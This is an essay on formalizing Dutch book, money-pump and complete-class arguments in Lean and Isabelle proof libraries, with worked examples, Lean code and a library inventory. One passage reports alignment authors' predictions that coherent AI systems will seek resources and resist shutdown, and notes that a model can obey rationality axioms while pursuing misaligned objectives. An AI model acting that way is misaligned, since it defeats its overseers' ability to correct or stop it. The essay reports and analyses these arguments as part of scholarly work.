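# Formalizing coherence arguments: Dutch books, money pumps and complete-class theorems in proof libraries

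## The three arguments and what a proof library is

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose beliefs or preferences break certain formal rules will, in some situation, end up worse off by its own standards than it had to. Dutch book arguments are meant to show that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that preferences should obey certain rules, such as not running in a circle. A third argument starts from Abraham Wald's complete-class theorem, a result in statistics that links sensible rules for acting on evidence to the rules that a user of probabilities would pick. Writers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, cite all three as reasons to expect capable AI systems to maximize expected utility, meaning that they rank options by the probability-weighted average value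 of the outcomes.

Each argument combines mathematics with claims about agents. Software can now check the mathematics line by line, but it can't check a claim about what a rational agent would never do. Anyone writing a formal proof must therefore first separate the two.

### Dutch books

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes a proposition. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. The agent would then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets at those prices, the agent pays $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains, so it is certain to lose 20 cents.

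The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the standard form of a bet, which comes from Bruno de Finetti. A bet on a proposition H has a stake S and a price qS, where q is the betting quotient. The buyer nets S − qS if H is true and −qS if H is false. A negative stake turns the buyer into a seller. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. By the Dutch book theorem, such a set exists whenever the quotients violate the probability axioms, which require no negative values, a value of 1 for tautologies, and addition for propositions that cannot both be true. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

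It is safer to define a bet as fair when its price equals the credence times the stake. Another common definition is that a fair bet has an expected value of zero. For the 60-cent rain ticket, that value is 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.4 × $0.60 = 0, but this assumes that the credence in a dry day is 0.4, one minus the credence in rain. This agent's actual credence in a dry day is 0.6, which makes the expected value minus 12 cents.

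*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, splits the argument into three premises. Only the second, the theorem, is mathematics. The first connects credences to decisions. Under it, an agent with credence p pays pS for a bet with stake S, and pays for a bundle of bets the sum of what it would pay for each one alone (the "package principle"). The third is the norm that it is irrational to make decisions that lose money in every possible world when one could avoid making them.

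One can dispute both outer premises. The rain example relies heavily on the package principle, since an agent that would pay 60 cents for either ticket might still decline to pay $1.20 for the pair, which always pays exactly a dollar. The agent can also refuse to bet at all. And if the bookmaker took the other side of both bets, the agent would collect $1.20, pay out $1.00 and have a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this symmetry to build a mock "Czech Book" argument for violating the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he also showed how to stop the two arguments from cancelling each other out, by assuming that agents should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. None of these objections affects the theorem, because they all concern the outer premises.

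### Money pumps

Money-pump arguments are stated in terms of a preference relation, "X is at least as preferred as Y". An agent strictly prefers X to Y when the relation holds only in that direction, and is indifferent when it holds both ways. When it holds in neither direction, the agent has a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the egg.

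The things an agent ranks are prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. Both definitions come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which opens with a professor in 1955 and three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

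The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first contract offers more prestige for only slightly less pay. But C pays a lot more than A, so the professor prefers C to A. The professor starts with contract A, and the dean asks for $20 to change it to C, then $20 to change C to B, then $20 to change B back to A. The professor pays each time and finishes with the original contract, $60 poorer.

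The professor did not know which offers were coming, and losing to somebody with better information need not be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance. He also simplifies the example so that only the last trade costs anything. The agent then finishes with A⁻, a souring of A, which is a prospect just like A except that it is slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about.

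An agent that reasons backward from the last offer avoids the standard pump. It foresees that if it held B, it would accept A⁻. Taking B at the second offer would therefore leave it with A⁻, and since it prefers C to A⁻, it declines and keeps C, having paid nothing. Gustafsson responds with other sequences of offers that do exploit an agent with foresight, using assumptions about how such an agent chooses. One assumption is that only the part of the sequence still ahead matters to a choice.

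Thornley objects that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because their conclusions depend on "substantive assumptions" that might well be false. He is right about the conclusions as people usually state them, but one can include the assumptions in the statement. "If an agent has these preferences, faces this sequence of offers and chooses by this rule, then it ends up with A⁻" is an ordinary mathematical claim, and a small one. Proving it does not make the choice rule more plausible as an account of real agents.

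A formal proof shows whether the list of assumptions is complete. In the backward reasoning above, the agent prefers C to A⁻. Inferring this from its preferences for C over A and A over A⁻ requires transitivity, which is easy to overlook and can't be assumed here because the agent's preferences are cyclic. Gustafsson adds the preference for C over A⁻ as a separate, plausible supposition, and a formal proof couldn't be completed without it.

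### The complete-class theorem

The University of Washington lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* give a small example. Urn 1 holds 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Somebody draws one ball from one of the urns, and a statistician who sees only its colour has to guess which urn it came from. The loss is 10 for guessing urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1, 6 for the opposite mistake, and 0 for a correct guess.

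These costs are the losses. A decision rule assigns a guess to each colour. Its risk in each state of the world, here each urn, is its expected loss in that state. There are eight rules without randomization. The last column of the table follows from the formula for average risk in the notes.

| Colours after which the rule guesses urn 1 | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Prior probabilities of urn 1 for which the rule is best |
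|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 | 0 to 0.146 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.146 to 0.545 |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 | never best |
| red | 9 | 2.4 | never best |
| red, blue | 7 | 4.8 | never best |
| red, green | 2 | 3.6 | never best |
| blue, green | 1 | 3.6 | 0.545 to 0.706 |
| all three | 0 | 6 | 0.706 to 1 |

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. The "green" rule dominates "blue", "red" and "red, blue", and "blue, green" dominates "red, green". The other four rules are admissible, meaning that no rule dominates them. A prior assigns probabilities to the states before the ball appears, and a Bayes rule minimizes average risk under some prior. The Bayes rules in the table are the same four rules, and for every prior at least one of them minimizes average risk.

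The complete-class theorem is that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, given finitely many states, actions and observations, and rules that may randomize. The notes prove it only by pointing to a picture. Without randomization, the theorem would be false. Demski's essay *Complete Class* has an example with two possible worlds and three actions, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in the two worlds, where higher is better. Neither of the other actions dominates the first, but no prior makes the first best, because under any prior at least one of the others has an expected value of 5.5 or more. If the agent may toss a fair coin to choose between the second and third actions, it gets an expected 5.5 in both worlds, which dominates the first action, so the first is no longer admissible.

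The theorem supports a conclusion about an agent only if the agent already has a numerical loss for every action in every state, judges rules by their risks alone, and will not use a dominated rule. The first requirement is a strong one. Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot be a reason for having them. On the last requirement, Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, warns that an inadmissible rule need not be dominated by every admissible one. In the table, "red, green" is inadmissible and "all three" is admissible, but switching from the first to the second raises the risk from 3.6 to 6 if the ball came from urn 2. Inadmissibility guarantees only that some better rule exists, and although that rule is easy to find here, it may be hard to find in a large problem.

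Demski nevertheless thinks the complete-class theorem is the best of the three foundations. In his view, Dutch books and money pumps depend on hypothetical games with an exploiter, while the theorem is about the decision the agent actually faces.

### Why alignment authors cite these results

Coherence arguments are attractive because they offer a mathematical reason to expect certain properties in AI systems that do not exist yet and so cannot be inspected. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), argues that if people cannot see a powerful machine intelligence defeating its own aims, it will look to them as if it had probabilities and a utility function, a numerical scale of how much it wants each outcome. Steve Omohundro's talk *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) likewise presents a utility function as the way for a self-improving system to weigh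 conflicting goals. Authors often go on to predict that such a system will seek resources and resist shutdown, which is why the premises attract so much scrutiny. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his examples fall short of proofs and are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He names the complete-class theorem as, to his knowledge, the real argument, but says he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. Showing that a system is coherent would not settle whether it is safe. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes using decision theory's representation theorems to study AI behaviour, notes that a model can satisfy axioms of rationality while pursuing misaligned objectives.

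### Proof assistants and proof libraries

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best known. A proof library is a maintained collection of machine-checked definitions and theorems, such as Lean's Mathlib or Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs. A proof of the complete-class theorem, for instance, needs convex sets and a theorem about separating them with a flat boundary, which are much easier to import from a library than to build.

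The arithmetic of the rain example looks like this in Lean, with Mathlib loaded:

```lean
theorem rain_book (p q : ℝ) (h : p + q > 1) :
    (1 - p) + (0 - q) < 0 ∧ (0 - p) + (1 - q) < 0 := by
  constructor <;> linarith
```

The first line introduces two real numbers, p and q, and a hypothesis, h, that their sum is greater than 1. The second line states the conclusion that the total payoff is negative if it rains and negative if it doesn't. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which splits the conclusion into its two halves and proves each with `linarith`, a routine for linear inequalities. Readers don't have to trust `linarith`, because it produces a detailed proof that a separate and much smaller program, the kernel, checks.

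Neither rain nor an agent appears in this theorem. Readers supply the interpretation that p is a credence and that somebody with this credence would pay p for the ticket. A more ambitious formalization could define an agent with a credence function and a rule for accepting bets, and include the package principle as an explicit hypothesis beside h. The kernel would then check what follows from the package principle, but not whether anyone should accept it.

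Every proof assistant also takes some principles as given. Lean has three standard axioms, and according to a user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Mathlib adds no others. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` is used to build new objects by treating related things as the same, as in constructing the integers or the real numbers. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any collection known to be non-empty, without specifying which one. Course notes from the Lean Forward project point out that it implies both the axiom of choice and the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false. Ordinary mathematicians use all of these principles without comment, so a theorem that depends only on these three axioms is acceptable by their standards.

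In Lean, the placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof is `sorry`, which closes any goal, true or false. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but the editor can still show double check marks beside a theorem that relies on another, unfinished result. The Lean reference manual therefore recommends the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. If any proof in the chain is unfinished, the output includes the axiom `sorryAx`. The command also lists any axiom that the file's author added, which can assume whatever the author found hard to prove.

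A stricter tool called comparator is meant for proofs from untrusted sources, which according to the manual include unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Someone trustworthy writes a file with the statements and a `sorry` in place of each proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted proofs establish exactly those statements, with the same underlying definitions and only the permitted axioms.

This strictness catches mistakes that can go unnoticed in informal proofs. The main theorem of *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* includes the false claim that an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms can never face a weak loss, meaning a set of fair bets that loses money in at least one possible world and makes money in none. A counterexample is an agent with credence 1 in rain and 0 in a dry day, which obeys the axioms. For this agent, the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar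 on a dry day is zero, so it may give one away. It then loses a dollar if the day is dry and breaks even if it rains. The post's geometrical proof fails where a credence is exactly zero, a case that is easy to miss in a drawing. Lean's kernel would reject any proof of the claim as stated. The claim becomes true if one replaces the weak loss with a sure loss, meaning a loss in every possible world, or requires the agent to give every possible world positive credence.

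Stating a claim precisely can also make it possible to disprove. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes the general claim that agents should be utility maximizers as too vague to disprove, turns it into an exact conjecture about a class of games, and refutes that conjecture with a counterexample.

According to its manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Suppose someone formalizing the Dutch book theorem writes that the agent's fair bets lose money in some state, when the argument requires a loss in every state. The kernel will accept a proof, and `#print axioms` will show no problem. But the result is then true of almost everyone, including a coherent agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in a dry day, who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and loses the 60 cents if it doesn't.

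## What proof libraries contain and how to search them

Anyone planning to formalize a coherence argument should first check whether someone has already done it, and which of the theorems it depends on can be imported. A search for the usual names can miss relevant theorems, because philosophers, economists and statisticians reached overlapping results under different names. It can also turn up theorems that have a famous name but are weaker than the textbook version.

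It makes sense to search by name first, then by mathematical content, then in library indexes and source code, and finally in stand-alone repositories and papers. Each search should be recorded with its date and, where possible, a version number, because libraries now grow quickly. *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) counts 14 fully or partly formalized research papers on 11 June 2026 and 24 by 3 July. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho 2026) reports growth from 330 catalogued results to 804 between two of its versions.

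### Searching by name

Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, also calls the Dutch book theorem "de Finetti consistency", "de Finetti coherence" and the "fundamental theorem of probability". "De Finetti's theorem" alone is ambiguous because it more often means a result about observations whose order carries no information, which Mundici also proves.

Some obvious search terms work badly in proof libraries. A search for "coherence" also returns results on category theory and financial risk measures. "Bayes rule" mostly returns the formula for conditional probabilities, so "complete class" and "admissible" are better terms for finding Wald's theorem. For money pumps, "cyclic preferences", "dynamic consistency" and "sequential choice" are worth adding.

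Searching for a good list of names can still miss the most relevant work. The known formalization closest to the Dutch book theorem is an Isabelle entry, *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty 2026), which characterizes the sets of bets that guarantee a profit. Neither its title nor its abstract contains the words "Dutch book".

### Searching by mathematical content

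A library may already contain a theorem about bets, stated without mentioning them. Farkas' lemma is the best example. Given a matrix A and a vector b, either some vector x with no negative entries solves Ax = b, or some vector y satisfies yᵀA ≥ 0 and yᵀb < 0, but not both.

To apply it to the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day, let the columns of A stand for the two kinds of weather and the rows for three things one can hold: a rain ticket, a dry-day ticket and a dollar. The entries are what each pays, and b lists the prices:

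| | Pays if it rains | Pays if dry | Price (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dry-day ticket | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Dollar | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A solution x would be a pair of probabilities that match the ticket prices and add up to 1. None exists, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so by the lemma there is a suitable y. One such y is (−1, −1, 1), which means selling the agent both tickets and setting a dollar aside. The dollar covers the payout in either weather, so yᵀA = (0, 0). The cost is yᵀb = −0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = −0.2, a 20-cent profit for the bookmaker. A library with Farkas' lemma therefore contains most of the mathematics of the Dutch book theorem for finitely many bets.

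Economists know a closely related result as the no-arbitrage theorem, or the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. An arbitrage is a trade that cannot lose money and might make some. The theorem links the absence of arbitrage to the existence of probabilities, positive for every possible state, under which each price equals an expected payoff. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) presents this theorem and de Finetti's as one result with two interpretations, one about belief and one about prices. Doty disagrees about at least one version of the connection, calling the link between the Isabelle entry and the finance theorem "purely superficial" because the finance theorem leaves out how traders place and match orders.

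When searching, it is safer to assume that coherence and the absence of arbitrage are related and to look under both names. But the differences matter when deciding whether somebody has formalized the Dutch book theorem. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) shows that coherence is weaker than the absence of arbitrage. For example, a coherent agent with credence 0 in a dry day offers an arbitrage to anyone who takes a free dry-day ticket from it.

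The same mathematics underlies coherent risk measures, which are rules that assign to each uncertain loss an amount of capital to hold against it, subject to conditions such as never requiring more capital for two positions together than the total for each separately. The Lean library *formal-mathfin*, which Coelho maintains, contains a proof that with finitely many states every such rule amounts to taking the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. As in the Dutch book theorem, probabilities follow from conditions that do not mention them. The proofs of this result and of the library's finite no-arbitrage theorem both use the lemmas about separating cones in `ConvexDuality.lean`. Anyone formalizing a Dutch book theorem may find that file more useful than either theorem.

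For the complete-class theorem, the related results to look for are separation theorems for convex sets and minimax theorems. Mathlib has several separation theorems, but the names of the main ones begin with `geometric_hahn_banach`, so a search for "separating hyperplane" can miss them. The minimax theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games. If both players have finitely many actions and may randomize, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit them. In a statistical problem, the opponent is nature, which picks the state of the world, and a prior is a randomized choice by nature.

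Bayes risk is the lowest average risk achievable under a given prior, and minimax risk is the lowest achievable worst-case risk. Mathlib's *Basic properties of the risk of an estimator* proves that the highest Bayes risk over all priors is at most the minimax risk, and lists their equality "in many cases" as work still to do. Such to-do lists are worth searching because they are one of the few places where a library's maintainers record what is missing. Search engines often return copies of Mathlib's documentation hosted by other projects, which may be out of date, so one should check the current source before concluding that an item is still open.

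### Indexes, source code and stand-alone projects

Reservoir, the package index for Lean, lists only packages that meet its inclusion criteria, so a public project may be missing from it. Loogle searches Mathlib for theorems by the definitions they mention or the shape of their statements, which helps when the name is unknown. Isabelle's `find_theorems` command does the same for the theories the user has loaded. Every AFP entry has an abstract, but it won't mention every lemma, so the theory files are worth searching too.

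Looking up a package by name in the index can also lead to the wrong library. Two unrelated Lean libraries called EconCSLib appeared in June 2026, one by Garg and one by Bei and colleagues. The package in Reservoir's *EconCSLib* (2026), version 0.1.0 of 10 July, appears from its description to be Garg's. Garg has since renamed the project *AppliedModelingLib*.

Related-work sections are the quickest way to find projects that are missing from the indexes or that use other proof assistants. Garg, for instance, cites a 2017 library of algorithmic game theory in Rocq. Coelho cites earlier Isabelle work on option pricing and points to a companion paper on the no-arbitrage theorem, *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026). A search for "Dutch book" would probably miss all of these.

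The other proof assistants need different search methods. Most of Metamath's mathematics is in one large file, `set.mm`, and Mizar has a single central library, so a text search can cover much of the material in either. Rocq and Agda developments are spread over many repositories, and HOL is a family of systems, including HOL Light and HOL4, with separate collections. The searches for the inventory below covered none of these systems, so its negative findings do not apply to them.

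### What EconCSLib covers

In *EconCSLib*, Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a Lean library for computational economics with over 40,000 lines of code, over 1,300 theorems and lemmas, and no axioms beyond the standard ones. The completed proofs they list include Farkas' lemma, strong duality for linear programming, the minimax theorem (derived from a theorem of Loomis), Arrow's theorem on voting, and the Brouwer fixed-point theorem. The library also has game trees, subgames and backward induction. The paper mentions no Dutch book, money pump or complete-class theorem, but someone formalizing one of them could reuse much of this material.

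In the library, Bei and colleagues require a preference to be reflexive, transitive and total, where "total" means that the agent can compare any two options. This definition is standard in economics, but it causes a problem for anyone formalizing money-pump arguments, which are about agents that break these rules. The professor with the three contracts has no preference relation in this sense, and neither does anyone with a preferential gap.

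A money-pump theorem about the library's `Pref` type would therefore have contradictory hypotheses, and Lean would accept any conclusion whatsoever. The following illustration, which needs only Mathlib, shows why. `R x y` means that x is at least as preferred as y:

```lean
theorem anything_follows {A : Type*} (R : A → A → Prop)
    (trans : ∀ x y z, R x y → R y z → R x z)
    (a b c : A) (hab : R a b) (hbc : R b c) (hac : ¬ R a c)
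    (conclusion : Prop) : conclusion :=
  absurd (trans a b c hab hbc) hac
```

The hypothesis `hac` holds for the professor, who strictly prefers C to A. The same proof would work whether the conclusion was that the professor loses $60 or that the professor loses nothing. Coelho reports a mistake of this kind in the finance library, where a review found a convergence theorem whose hypothesis nothing could satisfy. The automatic checks had missed the problem.

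The remedy is to start from a relation with no assumed properties and add only the conditions that the argument allows. This fits the library's policy of keeping assumptions local to the theorems that need them. Backward induction needs similar care, because an agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C has no best option among the three, so its choice can't be predicted by finding one.

*Game Theory in Lean4*, a separate library, also covers preferences, minimax and backward induction. Reservoir's *GameTheory* page lists its version as 4.33.1. The library can encode sequential games in several ways, including as extensive-form games, multi-agent influence diagrams and factored-observation stochastic games, and all of these encodings compile into a shared core.

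Garg's library is much larger than the one by Bei and colleagues, at 986,391 lines including the formalized papers, but it is harder to search. A language model wrote the code, and no human has systematically checked the shared definitions. According to the June status table, human reviewers had looked at translated statements from only one of the 14 papers, covering 10 of that paper's 17 statements. Garg acknowledges that it may be unclear what such a library contains until somebody needs a particular result.

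### Inventory, 5 December 2026

| Result | Library and version or date | Exact match or relative | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch book theorem, bets made together | AFP, Doty, 3 February 2026 | Close relative | Credences that break the probability axioms, and a proof that a losing set of bets then exists |
| | *formal-mathfin* 1.10.0, no-arbitrage theorem | Relative | Credences, and a version that rules out only sure losses |
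| Dutch book theorem, bets made over time | Not yet searched for | Unknown | Unknown |
| Money pump | None found; game trees and backward induction in EconCSLib (Bei and colleagues, June 2026) and in *Game Theory in Lean4* 4.33.1 | Supporting tools only | The sequence of offers, a choice rule for agents with cyclic or incomplete preferences, and the theorem |
| Complete-class theorem | None found; risk and Bayes risk in Mathlib, undated copy of the documentation | Supporting tools only | The theorem |
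| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | AFP, document of 6 February 2026; also a Lean 4 development | Exact match | Any argument for accepting its axioms |
| Separation theorems and Farkas' lemma | Mathlib (separation); *formal-mathfin* 1.10.0 (cones); EconCSLib, June 2026 (Farkas) | Exact match | AFP not yet searched |
| Minimax theorem | EconCSLib, June 2026; *Game Theory in Lean4* 4.33.1 | Exact match for finite games | In Mathlib, the equality of highest Bayes risk and minimax risk |

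### How much a search result shows

A library can contain a theorem under the right name without proving it. Bei and colleagues include open problems as Lean theorems with `sorry` in place of a proof, so a text search will find statements that nobody has proved. Running `#print axioms` on a theorem shows whether it depends on `sorry`, but not whether it assumes the difficult step as a hypothesis.

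In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) name the theorem `wakker_IV_2_7` after a result by Peter Wakker, which uses conditions on preferences to derive a utility function that adds up the contributions of separate attributes. The Lean version assumes the construction of that function, which is the hard part, and they document this openly. The axiom report is still clean, because a hypothesis in a theorem's statement isn't an axiom. Coelho calls such results "reduced cores" and counts 20 of them among the 804 in the finance library. One is the Dalang–Morton–Willinger theorem, the no-arbitrage theorem for several periods on a general probability space. The library's version assumes the one-period step. A user therefore has to read the full statement of any theorem they find, including the definitions it uses.

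A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. One web search and one preprint search found no formalization of money pumps, and one web search found none of the complete-class theorem. Earlier searches for both also found nothing. These results make it unlikely that a well-publicized formalization exists in Lean or Isabelle, but they can't rule out a lemma with an unhelpful name, a student's repository, or unpublished work. In June, for example, Garg had about five more papers in progress in a private repository. Searches can also miss libraries that are mentioned elsewhere. The documentation of *Game Theory in Lean4* compares it with a library called MathEconLib, but a web search found no page for that library.

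If the gaps are real, the difficulty of formalizing the results is probably not the reason. Garg, who has written none of the project's Lean code, estimates that the AI use logged by 5 June would have cost about $16,000 at list prices. That is roughly $900 for each of the 13 papers then in the public repository and the five or so still in progress. A money-pump proof is much shorter than most research papers.

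A lack of incentive is a more plausible explanation. The proofs are short, and mathematicians gain little prestige by formalizing them. For money pumps, people also disagree about what to formalize. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that even the versions with more sophisticated agents depend critically on Gustafsson's assumption of decision-tree separability, which says that only what lies ahead matters. Someone who rejects this assumption has little reason to formalize the argument. Formalizing it also requires choosing a definition of a decision tree, and there is no standard one.

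The complete-class theorem is standard textbook mathematics with an agreed statement, so neither disagreement explains its absence. A more likely explanation is that formal decision theory is still young. For example, Mathlib's page on Bayes estimators postpones a general existence result until the library has theorems about choosing minimizers in a measurable way. The finite version of the complete-class theorem doesn't need those theorems, so it could be formalized now.

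## Stating and proving the Dutch book theorem for bets made together

The simplest Dutch book theorem concerns an agent that makes all its bets at one moment and settles them later, learning nothing in between. The proof fits on a page, but most of the difficulty is in choosing what to assume about the events, the stakes, the prices and the kind of loss. Small changes to these assumptions produce different theorems, and a few produce false statements.

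### The finite theorem

Suppose there are finitely many states of the world and a finite list of events. Each state has a truth vector, which lists the truth values of the events in that state, 1 for true and 0 for false. For the two events "rain" and "dry", the truth vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent's credences form a vector p of the same length, such as (0.6, 0.6). If the agent bets with stake bᵢ on each event i, its total payoff in a state with truth vector v is

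b·(v − p) = b₁(v₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(vₙ − pₙ).

The convex hull of the truth vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. These weights form a probability distribution over the states, and the i-th entry of the average is the probability of event i. A credence vector is therefore in the hull exactly when it matches some probability distribution. In the rain example, the hull is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which contains (0.6, 0.4) but not (0.6, 0.6).

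The theorem is that stakes with a negative total payoff in every state exist if and only if p lies outside the hull. In Lean:

```lean
theorem dutch_book {Ω ι : Type*} [Fintype Ω] [Fintype ι]
    (v : Ω → ι → ℝ) (p : ι → ℝ) :
    (∃ b : ι → ℝ, ∀ ω, ∑ i, b i * (v ω i - p i) < 0) ↔
      p ∉ convexHull ℝ (Set.range v) := by
  sorry
```

`Ω` is the set of states, `ι` indexes the events, and `v ω i` is the truth value of event i in state ω. The statement allows `v ω i` to be any real number, not just 0 or 1, so it also covers gambles with real-valued payoffs. De Finetti called the prices of such gambles previsions and built his theory on them.

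The `sorry` stands for a proof with two halves. The easy half is the converse Dutch book theorem, which says that an agent whose credences match a probability distribution cannot suffer a sure loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, a paper in the philosophical literature on Bayesian updating, notes that this follows from considering expectations. When the states are weighted by the matching distribution, the average of v is p, so the average payoff is b·(p − p) = 0. If the payoff were negative in every state, its average would be negative too, so there must be a state where the agent doesn't lose.

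The other half has to produce a losing set of bets whenever p lies outside the hull.

1. The hull is closed and bounded, so it has a point c nearest to p. Let d = c − p, which is not zero.
2. For any truth vector v, the points c + t(v − c) with t between 0 and 1 also lie in the hull. Their squared distance from p is |d|² + 2t d·(v − c) + t²|v − c|². If d·(v − c) were negative, a small t would give a point nearer to p than c. So d·(v − c) ≥ 0.
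3. It follows that d·(v − p) = d·(v − c) + d·(c − p) ≥ |d|², which is positive.
4. The stakes b = −d therefore lose at least |d|² in every state.

For the credences (0.6, 0.6), the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5), so the stake on each event is 0.1 and the loss is 2 cents whatever the weather. Multiplying the stakes by ten gives the familiar 20-cent loss on two $1 tickets.

Someone writing this in Lean can replace the first three steps with Mathlib's `geometric_hahn_banach_point_closed`, which separates a point from a closed convex set. The theorem gives an abstract linear function, so the remaining work is the routine step of evaluating it on the coordinate vectors to get the stakes. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, instead proves Farkas' lemma with an algorithm that finds a nearest point in finitely many steps. Applied to credences, such an algorithm produces either a matching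 distribution or a losing set of bets.

### Incomplete lists of events

Philosophers usually state the theorem in terms of violating the probability axioms, whereas the Lean statement above uses the convex hull. The two versions are equivalent if the agent has a credence in every set of states, but not always if the agent has credences in only some of them.

In a race between three horses with exactly one winner, an agent might assign credence 0.5 to each of the events "the first horse loses", "the second horse loses" and "the third horse loses". None of these credences is negative, none of the events is certain, and no two of them exclude each other, so the credences violate no axiom that applies to the list. But exactly two horses will lose, so the probabilities of the three events must add up to 2, while the agent's credences add up to 1.5. The agent will sell a $1 ticket on each event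 for $1.50 in total and then pay out $2. A formal theorem whose hypothesis was "p satisfies the axioms wherever they apply to the list" would wrongly imply that this agent is safe from a Dutch book.

If the agent does have a credence c in every event, the losing bets can be written down without any geometry:

| Violation | The agent's bets | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| c(A) is negative | sell A | at most c(A) |
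| A is certain and c(A) < 1 | sell A | c(A) − 1 |
| A is certain and c(A) > 1 | buy A | 1 − c(A) |
| A and B exclude each other and c(A or B) < c(A) + c(B) | buy A and B, sell "A or B" | c(A or B) − c(A) − c(B) |
| A and B exclude each other and c(A or B) > c(A) + c(B) | sell A and B, buy "A or B" | c(A) + c(B) − c(A or B) |

Every payoff in the last column is negative, and every stake is a single ticket. Only incomplete lists require the separation argument, but realistic lists are incomplete because no agent has stated a credence in everything.

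Another decision is whether the agent bets on events or on sentences. An event is a set of states, so two logically equivalent sentences describe the same event and automatically have the same credence. The theorem can cover an agent that fails to notice an equivalence only if credences attach to sentences. Each state must then assign truth values that respect the logic, or impossible combinations of truth values will count as states.

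### Sure loss, weak loss and the finance theorems

Forbidding weak losses as well as sure losses gives a stronger theorem. An agent avoids both if and only if its credences match a distribution that gives every state positive probability. In the rain example, this condition removes the two endpoints of the segment, where the agent is certain of the weather. The result also depends on which states the author lists. For example, an agent that is certain a coin won't land on its edge can suffer a weak loss if "edge" is one of the states, but not otherwise.

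The two versions are easy to mix up. The central theorem of Albanese's book is the weak-loss version, and its formula correctly rules out any combination of bets whose gain is never negative and not always zero. But Albanese then describes this condition as de Finetti's coherence, "no admissible combination of bets yields a sure gain". An agent that is certain of rain satisfies the description but not the condition. Anyone formalizing from the description would have to derive strictly positive probabilities from the absence of sure gains, which is impossible.

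The weak-loss version is already in Lean under a financial name. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* describes a theorem, `hasEMM_multi_iff_not_hasArbitrage`, about finitely many assets and finitely many states. It equates two conditions:

- some strictly positive probability vector gives every asset's excess return a mean of zero;
- no portfolio has an excess return that is never negative and is positive in some state.

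Let asset i be a $1 ticket on event i, and let its excess return be vᵢ − pᵢ, its payout minus the agent's price. The mean excess return is then zero exactly when the probability of event i is pᵢ. A forbidden portfolio, with its signs reversed, is a set of bets that gives the agent a weak loss. The weak-loss Dutch book theorem is therefore a special case and needs no further mathematics. The substitution also shows that the link between de Finetti and finance is exact here, even if Doty is right that the link to order-based betting markets is superficial.

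The library's more general theorem, `ftap_one_period_vector`, needs more care:

```lean
theorem ftap_one_period_vector (hY : Measurable Y) :
    NoArbitrage P Y ↔ ∃ Q, IsEMM P Y Q
```

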